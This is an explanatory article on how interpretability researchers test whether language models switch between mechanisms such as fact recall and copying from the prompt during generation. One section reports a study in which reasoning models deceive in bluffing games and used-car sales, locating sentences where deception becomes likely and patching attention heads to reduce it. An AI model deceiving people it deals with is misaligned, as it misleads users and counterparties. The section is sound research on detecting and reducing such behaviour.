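# Causal tests for whether a language model switches mechanisms at a given generation step

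## What a mechanism switch is and how one could be observed

A mechanism switch happens when different parts of a language model start driving its output partway through a text. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next fragment is. A *mechanism* is a set of components that together carry out one identifiable computation, such as recalling a fact or copying a word from the prompt. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer these computations, sometimes suspect a switch when the output changes character, for example when a model that has been stating facts from its training data begins to follow the wording of the prompt.

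### From one token to the next

Language models work on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. One open model, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model runs once for every token it produces. Each run gives a score, called a *logit*, to every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Each round is a *generation step*. The count starts at the first generated token, so prompt tokens have positions but no step number.

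Within a run, every token position has its own vector, a long list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied model from OpenAI). The vector passes through a stack of layers, twelve in that model. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one position by itself. Neither of them replaces the vector. Each adds its result to it, so that the vector x after layer l is

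x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a and m are the outputs of the attention block and the MLP. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the *residual stream*. They also showed that an attention block amounts to several *heads* that work in parallel and add their outputs separately. Because the contributions add up, two mechanisms can both push on the score of the same token, and a researcher can take out one component's contribution or swap it for another. The last stage is not additive, however. A normalisation and the softmax stand between the total and the probabilities, so a component that supplies half of a token's score does not thereby supply half of its probability.

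An attention head compares a *query* computed at the current position with a *key* computed at each position so far. The comparison yields a set of weights A that sum to 1, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the *values* v at those positions:

o(t) = Σ A(t,i) · v(i), for all positions i up to t

A mask prevents each position from attending to later ones. The software keeps the keys and values in memory instead of recomputing them, and a stored pair may contribute to the attention output at every later step (Kim and Park, 2026, *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*). Something the model computed at step 3 can therefore directly affect step 20.

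Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...*, proved that new tokens never alter the entries already in this store, and that the store and the incoming token together fully determine the next set of scores. The weights, which are the numbers set by training, also stay the same from the first step to the last. If recall drove step 19 and copying drives step 20, the stored keys and values and the newest token must therefore have led the same fixed components to contribute in different amounts, since there is no further hidden variable that could hold a "mode".

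Pakniyat complains that writers often conflate depth through the layers, which a model traverses in full within each generation step, with the sequence of steps. The complaint applies to mechanism switches too, because much of what researchers know about recall and copying concerns depth through the layers, while a switch takes place across steps.

### Recall, copying and a suspected switch at step 20

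Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Recall favours "Apple" as the next token and copying favours "Google". The copied token scored higher than the recalled one in 96% of 10,000 such prompts. At the last position, the scores of both tokens rose from layer to layer, and the copied token pulled ahead after the fifth layer. The experiment shows that the two mechanisms can compete over one token within a single generation step, but it does not test how control might move between them over the course of a sentence.

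For that, an invented case is easier to work with. Suppose a model's prompt contains a leaflet about the Eiffel Tower and a request for one sentence on the subject. The leaflet includes the words "it was the tallest structure on Earth until 1930" but does not mention where the tower stands, who built it or when. The model writes:

The Eiffel Tower in Paris, finished by Gustave Eiffel's company in 1889, was the tallest structure on Earth until 1930.

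Counting each word and punctuation mark as one token, the sentence takes 29 steps. The place, builder and completion date all appear before step 20 and must come from training, since the prompt does not contain them. From step 20 (the second "it") the words match the leaflet exactly. Step 20 is therefore the suspected *switch point*, the step at which one mechanism may take over from the other. But the record the tower held until 1930 is well known, and the model could have recalled that from training too, in much the same words, so we cannot tell from the text alone whether it switched mechanisms.

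An intervention can push a real model from one of these mechanisms to the other. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) recorded a model's hidden states on passages that were relevant to a question and on passages that were not, then computed the difference between the two groups' averages. Adding this vector to the hidden state at a chosen layer shifted the model towards recall, and subtracting it shifted the model towards copying. In Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, misleading passages had reduced accuracy on one question set to almost zero, and adding the vector brought it back to 66%. This required scaling the vector by 30, while a factor of 3 was enough to shift the model towards copying. Equal pushes therefore do not have equal effects, which complicates comparing the two mechanisms by pushing on each. The intervention also changed the answer to a whole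 question, and the study did not track a change partway through an answer.

"Recall" and "copying" may not name two separate things. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) located attention heads that tend to promote either the memorised or the in-context answer. But Ortu and colleagues found that the heads on the factual side work mainly by lowering the score of the copied token, and do little to raise the score of the true one. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) sets out the hypothesis that such heads suppress copying in general, including the copying of true statements. If that were true of the Eiffel Tower model, copying could appear to take over at step 20 because these heads stop suppressing it, while recall itself stays the same.

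### The control share and the four cases

To state the possibilities exactly, let C(t) be the size of the causal effect that copying has on the next token at step t, and R(t) the size of the effect that recall has. The *control share* is

w(t) = C(t) / (C(t) + R(t))

Copying's share of the two mechanisms' combined influence runs from 0, when all of the influence comes from recall, to 1, when all of it comes from copying. The share means little where neither mechanism has much effect, such as at a comma that grammar alone would produce.

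Some older networks compute such a number outright. The summarisation model of See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, calculated at each step a value g between 0 and 1 and used it to weight two sets of probabilities:

P(word) = g · V(word) + (1 − g) · S(word)

V is the probability of generating the word from the vocabulary, and S is the total attention on that word's occurrences in the source text. The share for copying is 1 − g. The survey *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2018) calls this a "soft-switch", as opposed to the "hard-switch" of related designs in which g can only be 0 or 1. General-purpose language models have no variable like g, so a researcher has to infer the share indirectly.

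Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, come closest to doing so. They learned two directions in a model's hidden state, one for knowledge from training and one for knowledge from the prompt. At each token of a written explanation, they measured how far the hidden state extends along the prompt direction (c) and the training direction (p), then computed the prompt's share, c / (c + p). The shares leaned slightly towards training while the models wrote their explanations. Near the final answer, they moved towards the prompt in examples where the two sources conflicted. The Eiffel Tower sentence seems to follow roughly the same course. Islam and colleagues also showed that the directions matter, since intervening on them changed the models' behaviour, but each token's ratio measures what the hidden state contains,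 not the fraction of causal influence.

We can use w(t) to distinguish four cases. In an *abrupt handover*, w stays near 0 up to step 19, jumps to near 1 within a token or two, and stays there. In a *gradual handover*, w starts and ends at the same values but climbs over many tokens, perhaps from step 15 to step 25. In a *blend*, both mechanisms influence the same token of the same run, so w lies well between 0 and 1. A gradual handover passes through a blend, but a blend can also occur without a handover. In a *between-run mixture*, which can only occur across a set of runs, w at a given step is 0 in some runs and 1 in all the others.

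People call both of the last two readings "a mixture of mechanisms." The invented values below give w(t) for three runs of the Eiffel Tower model under each reading.

| | Blend: step 10 | Blend: step 20 | Blend: step 28 | Between-run mixture: step 10 | Between-run mixture: step 20 | Between-run mixture: step 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Run 2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
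| Run 3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The averages in the bottom row are the same on the left and right at every step. On the left, both mechanisms act on each token from step 20 on. On the right, only one mechanism acts on each token. Runs 1 and 3 switch abruptly from one mechanism to the other, and run 2 recalls the whole sentence. Reporting only the averages therefore doesn't show which of these cases occurred.

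Runs could plausibly differ in this way. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) put memorised facts in conflict with statements in the prompt, and found that models lean more towards the memorised answer as the subject of the fact, or the information meant to overwrite it, becomes more frequent. A test set with both famous and obscure subjects could therefore produce a between-run mixture on its own. The study's main comparison averages the difference in probability between the two answers over many prompts, and a middling average is compatible with either half of the table.

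The same ambiguity appears in the formula of See and colleagues. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) treats g as the probability that the network is in generation mode for a given word, with the actual mode as a hidden choice. On that reading, when g = 0.33, a word has a 33% chance of coming from the vocabulary and otherwise comes from the source. Both readings give the same output probabilities, so sampled text cannot distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires looking at the computation, and this network calculates both sets of probabilities at every step and adds them.

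### Four tools, and which of them intervene

Lincroft and colleagues divide interpretability techniques into observational ones, which read a model's internal state without changing it, and interventional ones, which change the state and measure the effect on the output. The distinction matters here because w(t) is a share of causal influence.

A *probe* is a small classifier, often a single linear formula, that a researcher trains to read some property off the hidden state. For the Eiffel Tower model the property might be "this text comes from the leaflet", and plotting the probe's output over steps 1 to 29 gives a *probe trajectory*. A jump at step 20 would show that the hidden state carries the information from then on, but not that the model uses it. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of this gap. The researchers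 gave models small arithmetic problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?" and trained a separate probe for every combination of position, layer and variable. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, a probe could read the value of B, one of ten digits, about half of the time before the model had begun its written working. But when they replaced the hidden states over "B=2+3" in the problem with those from a different problem, the value the model later wrote for B hardly ever changed.

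That replacement is an example of *activation patching*, which intervenes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three passes through the model. The clean pass runs "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the internal activations. The corrupted pass runs a similar prompt with a different answer, "The Colosseum is in". The patched pass runs the corrupted prompt again, with one activation overwritten by its saved value from the clean pass, which makes the clean pass the *donor run*. Let D be the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". The effect of the patch is

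(D patched − D corrupted) / (D clean − D corrupted)

If D is 4 in the clean pass, −2 in the corrupted one and 1 in the patched one, the effect is 3/6, or 0.5, so this one activation restores half of the difference between the prompts. The figure usually falls between 0 and 1, but it describes one component at a time, and the effects of several components need not add up to 1, so it is not a control share. It can also depend on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. In the Eiffel Tower sentence, the donor run could use a leaflet that reads "until 1950", and the researcher would feed both runs the same first 27 output tokens (*teacher forcing*). The model predicts step 28 from the word "until", so the researcher would replace the copying heads' output at that word in the original run with their output from the 1950 run. If the prediction shifts from 1930 to 1950, those heads have real control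 over that token.

*Ablation* is also an intervention. It removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero, to an average or to a value from an unrelated input. Almost any removal does some damage, so the result needs a comparison. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) describes zeroing the activations behind selected stretches of a model's reasoning and comparing the loss of accuracy with the loss from zeroing matched stretches elsewhere in the same text. In the Eiffel Tower case, removing the copying heads at step 28 may leave "1930" in place even if copying had been driving that token, because recall supplies the same year. With the leaflet that reads "1950", the two mechanisms produce different years, so a return to "1930" after the removal would be evidence that copying had been driving the token.

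An *attribution method* is a procedure that assigns each component a share of responsibility for an output. Many involve no intervention. Ortu and colleagues converted the output of each attention block and MLP into token scores and recorded how much it favoured the copied token over the recalled one. Another common method multiplies each activation by the gradient of the answer's score, which is the rate at which the score would change if the activation changed slightly. This estimates the effect of a small intervention without carrying one out. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* uses this method to pick candidate reasoning steps to ablate and does not count the attribution itself as causal evidence. But researchers can also build an attribution from interventions, as Zhang and Nanda do by patching every head in turn and listing the effects. Those scores measure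 changes in the output that the interventions caused.

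## The view that models pass through distinct regimes with abrupt handovers

Some researchers think that a language model works through a long text in a few distinct regimes, with abrupt handovers between them. Within each regime, the hidden state changes from sentence to sentence in one characteristic way. For the Eiffel Tower sentence, this view implies a handover at about step 20.

The view has some initial appeal because a reasoning model's written working often falls into recognisable stages, such as setting up the problem, calculating, checking and answering. If these stages differ internally, switching between a few simple rules should predict the hidden state better than using one. Each rule should also apply for several sentences in a row, and a single sentence should sometimes settle the outcome. Researchers have reported evidence for all three predictions.

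### A hidden label that selects the rule

The usual tool is a *switching linear dynamical system*, a statistical model that researchers fit to recorded hidden states. At each recorded moment t there is a vector h(t), which the researcher can observe, and a discrete state s(t), a label from 1 to K, which the researcher has to infer. A transition matrix T gives the probability of moving from one state to another:

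P(s(t+1) = j, given s(t) = i) = T(i,j)

Each state has its own linear rule for producing the next vector:

h(t+1) = Aₛ h(t) + bₛ + e(t), where s = s(t)

The matrix Aₛ stretches and rotates the current vector, bₛ shifts it, and e(t) is random noise.

Suppose h is a single number and there is no noise. In state 1, h(t+1) = 0.5 h(t), which pulls h towards 0. In state 2, h(t+1) = 0.5 h(t) + 5, which pulls it towards 10. If h starts at 0 and state 2 takes over at the third reading, the values are 0, 0, 0, 5, 7.5, 8.75. The state label changes at once, but h takes several readings to approach 10, so a gradual curve in the hidden state does not rule out an abrupt handover. If T(1,1), the probability of staying in state 1 from one reading to the next, is 0.9, the system stays there for an average of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 readings.

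The researcher chooses K, and an algorithm called expectation-maximisation estimates the rules and the transition matrix. It starts from a guess at the rules and works out how probable each state is at each moment. It then refits the rules and the matrix using those probabilities, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

In this basic version, the next state depends only on the current one. A real language model has no such hidden label, so s(t) can only summarise the stored keys and values and the newest token. A "recurrent" version lets h(t) influence the transitions. *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (2024) explains that this amounts to dividing the space of hidden vectors into regions, each with its own linear rule. The two studies that fit regimes to language models use the basic version.

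### Clusters in the prediction errors

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, collected about 9,800 reasoning traces from eight open models. They recorded one final-layer vector at the end of each sentence, which gave them about 40,000 moves from one sentence to the next. To make the fitting practical, they kept only the 40 directions along which the vectors varied most, which captured about half of the variance.

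The researchers first used a single linear rule, with no regimes, to predict the next sentence's vector. Its R² was about 0.51, meaning that it accounted for about 51% of the variation. The distribution of its errors had several peaks, whereas a single linear rule with ordinary noise should have left just one. The researchers compared this to a particle that rests in one of several valleys until a random knock sends it over a ridge into another. They sorted the errors into clusters and chose the number of clusters using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which favors a close fit but penalizes each extra parameter, and a similar criterion called AIC. Both criteria favored four clusters. The researchers interpret these four regimes as phases of reasoning, such as systematic decomposition, answer synthesis, exploration and failure loops.

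A switching model with four states reached an R² of about 0.68 on held-out traces. In a separate comparison that changed only the number of states, the four-state model scored 0.74 and the one-state model scored 0.58. Switching between linear rules predicts these vectors better than a single linear rule does.

It is less clear that the peaks call for switching. Before the analysis, Carson and Reisizadeh discarded moves below a minimum size as jitter, and a path without its small moves looks more like a series of jumps. Their own analogy also allows another reading. The equation for a particle with two valleys is

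dx = (bx − ax³) dt + noise

The particle follows one smooth rule with no discrete label, yet with little noise it spends most of its time near two points, x = ±√(b/a). A straight line fits the curved pull badly and can leave errors that cluster according to which point the particle is near. The peaks are evidence against a single *linear* rule, but a single curved rule could also produce them.

### How long a regime lasts

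Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, compared base models with versions fine-tuned for reasoning. They suggest expecting regimes in the fine-tuned versions because reinforcement learning rewards a whole answer and so may favour staying with a strategy that is working, whereas next-token prediction applies no such pressure.

They split each trace into sentences at the punctuation and recorded the hidden state at each sentence's last token, one layer at a time. They compressed these vectors with a small neural network trained to place neighbouring sentences of a trace close together, then fitted the switching model and chose K by BIC. *Persistence* is the proportion of consecutive sentence pairs that share a state. The *effective number of states* discounts states that the model seldom occupies. *Transition structure* is the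 average distance between a row of the transition matrix and a row in which every state is equally likely to come next. The table gives averages over four sets of problems, with the base model first and the fine-tuned model second.

| Model pair | Persistence | Effective number of states | Transition structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70, 0.82 | 4.60, 4.65 | 0.48, 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.78, 0.79 | 2.60, 5.30 | 0.39, 0.61 |
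| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.78, 0.77 | 3.00, 5.80 | 0.43, 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 0.74, 0.79 | 5.25, 5.59 | 0.55, 0.60 |

Persistence rose clearly in the Llama pair and somewhat in the largest pair, but hardly changed in the other two. Only transition structure rose substantially in all four pairs, and Harrasse and colleagues treat it as their most consistent result. But it adds little to the other two columns. If staying in the same state is the only transition more likely than 1/K, the distance equals persistence minus 1/K. With the effective number of states in place of K, that formula reproduces all eight values in the last column to within about 0.02. In the two smaller Qwen pairs, the measure rose because BIC chose more states, not because the states lasted longer.

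A second comparison gives a much larger difference in persistence. The researchers fixed K at 5 and kept only the school-level maths problems that both versions of Qwen2.5-14B had solved, so better accuracy alone cannot explain the difference. The average unbroken stretch in one state was 2.86 sentences in the base model and 8.65 in the fine-tuned one.

The choice of K, however, may affect which model appears more persistent. When BIC chose K on the same benchmark, the base model was more persistent than the fine-tuned one (0.81 against 0.75). A theorem in the paper suggests why the order could reverse. Suppose a state covers half of all sentences and continues with probability 0.9. If two identical copies replace it and each sentence is assigned to one of them at random, the model fits the data equally well, but overall persistence falls by 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225, because the label keeps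 switching between copies. With K chosen by BIC, the base model had an effective 3.6 states and the fine-tuned model had 6.6, so fixing K at 5 may have given the base model duplicate states. The two comparisons also used different selections of problems, which could account for some of the reversal.

The states correspond to the roles that sentences play in the text. Harrasse and colleagues had another language model label each sentence by its role. In the smallest fine-tuned model, one state contained 78% of the sentences that dealt with uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work. This is the strongest evidence in either regime study that a state corresponds to a particular computation, though it links states to kinds of sentence and not to model components.

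### The sentence at which deception becomes likely

In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) looked for abrupt changes without fitting any regimes. They placed four reasoning models in five situations where deception is advantageous but no prompt asks for it, such as a bluffing card game and the sale of a used car with hidden faults. The rules of each situation determine whether an action counts as deceptive, so nobody has to judge the text.

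The method starts from a finished reasoning trace. The researchers cut the trace after sentence k, let the model write 50 new continuations from that point, and count how many end in deception:

p(k) = deceptive continuations / 50

If 12 of the 50 continuations are deceptive when the trace stops at sentence 29, and 35 are deceptive when it stops at sentence 30, p rises from 0.24 to 0.70, so sentence 30 has made deception much more likely. The researchers call a rise of more than 0.3 between adjacent sentences a deceptive *commitment juncture*. With 50 samples at each sentence, the standard error of the difference between two rates is at most about 0.1, so a rise of 0.3 is unlikely to be sampling noise.

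The share of deceptive traces with a juncture ranged from 16.0% in GPT-OSS-20B to 58.2% in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. On average, the first juncture came 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning. In three of the four models, most deceptive traces had no detected jump of this size. Smaller changes were far more common. About two thirds of the rises above 0.1 were below 0.2. To save computation, the search tests only 14 or 15 cut points per trace. It first looks for a point where p exceeds 0.5, then refines the interval with the largest rise over eight rounds. This locates jumps well but samples the gentler parts of the curve thinly.

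Attention also changes at these sentences. In one bluffing trace, the last token of the juncture sentence attended more to recent context, especially the sentence just before it, than the last token of the previous sentence did. Across many traces from the same game, attention to the current sentence rose relative to the three sentences before it. Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers to recognise junctures in four of the situations and tested them on the fifth. They scored each classifier by how often it ranked a real juncture above another sentence boundary, where guessing gives 0.5. Classifiers that used changes in where attention falls scored between 0.64 and 0.72, while those that used only the words never exceeded 0.55. Junctures therefore have a modest internal signature that carries over between situations, even though their vocabulary does not.

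A jump in p(k) is a change in the likely outcome and need not involve a change of mechanism. For example, after a model writes down a decision to bluff, the mechanism that produced the decision may also produce the bluff, with the written decision now part of its input.

### Discrete states from smooth data

The main objection to the regime models is that a fit with K states returns K states whatever the data look like. Suppose the control share rose in a straight line from 0 to 1 over a long answer. A simplified two-state model, in which each state predicts a constant value, would assign 0.25 to the first half and 0.75 to the second. It would place an abrupt switch in the middle and account for 75% of the variation. One state would account for none of the variation and four states for 94%, so adding states improves the fit even though the data contain no states. Only a comparison with a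 sloping line would reveal the mistake.

Full switching models can fail in the same way. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) for learning the latent components* (2022) describes a test on simulated data that combined two linear rules with gradually changing weights:

h(t+1) = (c₁(t) A₁ + c₂(t) A₂) h(t)

The weight on one rule rose along an S-shaped curve as the weight on the other fell, so the handover in the data was gradual. A two-state switching model recovered neither rule. It learned two similar states that each mixed the two rules, while a model with smoothly varying weights captured the transition. *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* describes a further artefact, in which the fitted label flips back and forth when the path runs close to a boundary between regimes. A researcher could easily mistake this for rapid switching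 in the system itself.

Good prediction does not rule out a blend of regimes either. To forecast the next vector, Carson and Reisizadeh average the rules of the four states, weighted by the probability of each state. They use a probability of 0.6 to express doubt about which rule applies, but the calculation would be the same if two rules acted together in proportions of 0.6 and 0.4. Harrasse and colleagues keep only the most probable state for each sentence, so a split of 55 to 45 gets the same label as a split of 99 to 1.

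BIC does not settle the matter either, because it only ranks the models a researcher fits. *Are Information criteria good enough to choose the right the number* (2023) points out that the best-scoring number of regimes may come from an incorrect model. *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (2017) tested the criteria on simulated data that departed slightly from the model's assumptions in seven ways, with 100 data sets for each. In all seven cases, BIC and AIC mostly chose too many states. Hidden states in a language model surely depart from a linear rule with Gaussian noise, so the choice of four regimes is weak evidence that there are four.

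A fair test would fit a switching model and a smooth nonlinear model to the same traces and compare their predictions on new ones. Carson and Reisizadeh came closest to this in a second experiment, where they inserted misleading prompts into reasoning dialogues of about 50 sentences and tracked how strongly the model endorsed the false claim. Endorsement usually stayed near 0 or rose sharply towards 1. They compared a three-state switching model with a gated recurrent unit, a small neural network that updates its memory by continuous amounts. For Llama-2-70B, the switching model had an R² of 0.72, higher than the network's, which the paper gives as 0.48 in one place and about 0.57 in another.

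That result favours regimes, but less strongly than the scores suggest. The researchers tried only one size of network and do not say whether the scores come from held-out traces. They also inserted the misleading prompts at fixed points, and a sudden change in input can cause a sudden change even in a smooth system. Their larger study, which left the model's reasoning undisturbed, compared the four regimes only with linear alternatives.

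Harrasse and colleagues also used a linear baseline. On the two maths benchmarks for which they tabulate the gain, a switching model improved R² by 0.035 to 0.116. The improvement was larger for the base model in all six pairs, which fits poorly with the idea that fine-tuning makes the regimes more distinct. The gain turned negative when they shuffled the sentences, so the states depend on the order of the text, but shuffling would also destroy a smooth path. Merrill and Srivastava fitted neither a linear nor a switching model.

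All three studies work at the sentence level, which is too coarse to answer the question about step 20. The whole Eiffel Tower sentence would be a single data point. In the deception traces, reasoning sentences average 9 to 15 words, so even a jump between adjacent sentences could take place over a dozen tokens. That would make it a gradual handover in the sense used here.

### What happened when researchers intervened

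Carson and Reisizadeh's only manipulation was misleading prompts, which changed the input, not the internal activations. Harrasse and colleagues describe two interventions. In one, they shuffled which linear rule belonged to which state, and prediction became much worse. This altered only their statistical model, not the language model. The fit would also get worse if someone cut a smooth curve into straight pieces and shuffled them.

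Their other intervention did change a language model. Every 20 tokens, they pushed the base model's hidden state towards the state that the fine-tuned model would most likely enter next. They used only problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts, so the baseline of zero is a result of that selection. With the push, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 60% of the school-level problems at least once in eight attempts, and the other five combinations of model and benchmark ranged from 22% to 46%. They do not report eight fresh attempts without the push, or with a random push of equal size, so some of the successes may be due to luck or to a general effect of disturbing the hidden state. Because the push recurred throughout the answer, the experiment also could not show whether anything changed at a particular point.

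Merrill and Srivastava intervened at the junctures. They paired the deceptive sentence with an honest continuation of the same opening text, then patched the outputs of selected attention heads from the honest version into the deceptive one. They chose the heads using the card game, and these made up 0.8% to 8.3% of each model's heads. In the other situations, the patch lowered the average per-token probability of the deceptive sentence by 31% to 77%, depending on the model. Patching random heads lowered it by 3% to 13% in three models and by 29% in GPT-OSS-20B.

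Another control used the same heads but took the donor activations from unrelated deceptive sentences. This lowered the probability by about 20% in three models and by 69% in GPT-OSS-20B, where the honest donor lowered it by 77%. Most of the effect in GPT-OSS-20B therefore seems to come from replacing the activations with almost anything, while the honest content matters more in the other three models.

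They also steered R1-Distill-Qwen-7B through the same heads for the first 50 tokens after the cut, and the rate of deception fell from 63.0% to 51.9%. The selected heads therefore influence what the model does at a juncture. To show that these heads take control there, the researchers would also have needed to patch them in sentences well before the juncture and find a much weaker effect.

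## The view that several mechanisms act on the same token at once

On a second view, several mechanisms usually add to the scores of the possible next tokens at each step, and an apparent switch is only a change in how much each one contributes. In the Eiffel Tower sentence, recall and copying would both be active well before and well after step 20, with copying perhaps contributing more towards the end.

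Several mechanisms could plausibly act on the same token at once, since every attention head and MLP adds its output to the same running total. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), an early example limited to recall, describes several separate mechanisms for retrieving a known fact. None is sufficient by itself, but their contributions add up to the correct answer. Because those mechanisms all favour the same token, it is hard to tell how much each one matters. The best evidence that mechanisms act together comes from an experiment that made three of them favour different tokens.

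### One patch, three different answers

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how models look up paired items in a prompt. In their main example, the prompt lists four people and what each one loves, then ends with a question about one of them. The donor run uses a second prompt, with the pairs shuffled and a question about someone else.

| | Original run | Donor run |
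|---|---|---|
| First pair | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Second pair | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Third pair | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Fourth pair | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

A model could find "tea" in the original run in three ways. A *positional* mechanism stores the number of the pair, 4, and retrieves the item in that pair. A *lexical* mechanism stores the name in the question, Tim, and retrieves the item paired with it. A *reflexive* mechanism stores a pointer to "tea" itself and follows it back to that word in the prompt.

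A model needs something like the reflexive mechanism, even though it sounds circular, because attention only reaches backwards. The lexical mechanism fails on the question "Who loves tea?" because the model processed "Tim" before "tea", so nothing stored at "Tim" can link it to tea. An earlier stage has to find the right pair and pass on a pointer to "Tim".

In an ordinary run, all three mechanisms lead to "tea", so the answer doesn't show which one the model used. The researchers therefore took the hidden state at the last token of the donor run, in the last layer before the model retrieves its answer, and patched it into the original run. That state carries the position 2, the name Ann and a pointer to "pie". In the original prompt, the second pair contains jam, Ann goes with ale, and "pie" is still present. The answer "jam" would point to the positional mechanism, "ale" to the lexical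 one and "pie" to the reflexive one, while "tea" would mean the patch had no effect.

"Pie" is also the correct answer in the donor run, so the patch might have carried over the finished answer rather than a pointer. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced "pie" in the donor prompt with "cod", a word that does not occur in the original prompt. The model did not answer "cod" when they patched the same layer as before, but it did when they patched one layer later. The state in the earlier layer must therefore contain a pointer, which fails when the word it points to is missing from the original prompt.

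Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the main experiment on nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using lists of 20 groups. Position almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the start or end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms accounted for many of the others, and most of the rest were items close to the one that position indicated. Earlier studies with two or three groups had found that position was enough to explain the answers. In the two models tested at every list length from 3 to 20, position became less reliable in the middle as the list grew, so a test on short lists alone would have missed the other two mechanisms.

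### Adding up three terms

To describe how the mechanisms combine, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote an equation for the score Y of the item in group i:

Y(i) = w_pos · N(i; P, σ²) + w_lex(L) · [i = L] + w_ref(R) · [i = R]

P, L and R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to (2, 1 and 3 in the example). N is a bell curve centred on P, with a width σ that depends on P. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of a single item.

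Suppose the positional term adds 1, 2, 1 and 0.1 to the scores of ale, jam, pie and tea, the lexical term adds 2 to ale, and the reflexive term adds 1.5 to pie. The totals are 3, 2, 2.5 and 0.1, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 49%, 18%, 30% and 3%. All three mechanisms influence this token. Ale comes first partly because the positional curve, though centred on jam, also raises the scores of jam's neighbours. Because the softmax comes after the sum, a steady change in one term can produce a much steeper change in the probabilities.

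To fit the equation, the researchers made 150 patches for each of the 8,000 combinations of P, L and R in a list of 20 groups. They averaged the probabilities for each combination, fitted the weights to 70% of the averages and tested the equation on held-out averages. Their similarity measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the predicted and actual probabilities are identical. The table gives the results for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Each group in this task contains a person, a type of music and an instrument, and the columns show which of the three the question asks for.

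| Terms in the equation | Person | Music | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Positional curve only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Same probability for every item | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The paper mainly compares the full equation, which scores about 0.95, with exact position alone, which scores about 0.44. This exaggerates the benefit of the extra mechanisms, because exact position puts all the probability on one item and scores worse than giving every item the same chance. The positional curve alone is a fairer comparison, and adding the other two mechanisms raises the score by 0.12 to 0.26.

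Dropping the positional term lowers the similarity by nearly 0.3 in every column. Dropping the lexical term hardly matters when the question asks for the person, who comes first in the group, and dropping the reflexive term hardly matters when it asks for the instrument, which comes last. In those two columns, the blend therefore consists mainly of two mechanisms. The equation also fitted a second task and a Qwen model well, with similarities of 0.92 to 0.95, but the researchers did not fit it to all nine models. They dropped terms from the equation, not components from the language model, so these decreases show how much each term helps the equation predict the output, not the effect of an ablation.

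Adding the mechanisms' contributions is only an approximation. The lexical contribution grew and the positional contribution shrank when the lexical mechanism pointed close to the positional item. The lexical contribution shrank when that mechanism pointed close to the reflexive item.

### Whether one run contains the whole blend

The weights in this equation depend on the queried item's position in the prompt, but not on the generation step, because the experiments cover only one token, the answer. The study therefore shows how several mechanisms can jointly influence one token, but not how their relative influence changes during generation.

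Averaging also can't rule out a mixture between runs rather than within each run. If ale and pie each average 50%, every run could have been evenly split, or half the runs could have given ale 100% and the other half pie 100%. The equation would fit both cases equally well because it only has to match the average. Counting which word ranked first most often has the same weakness.

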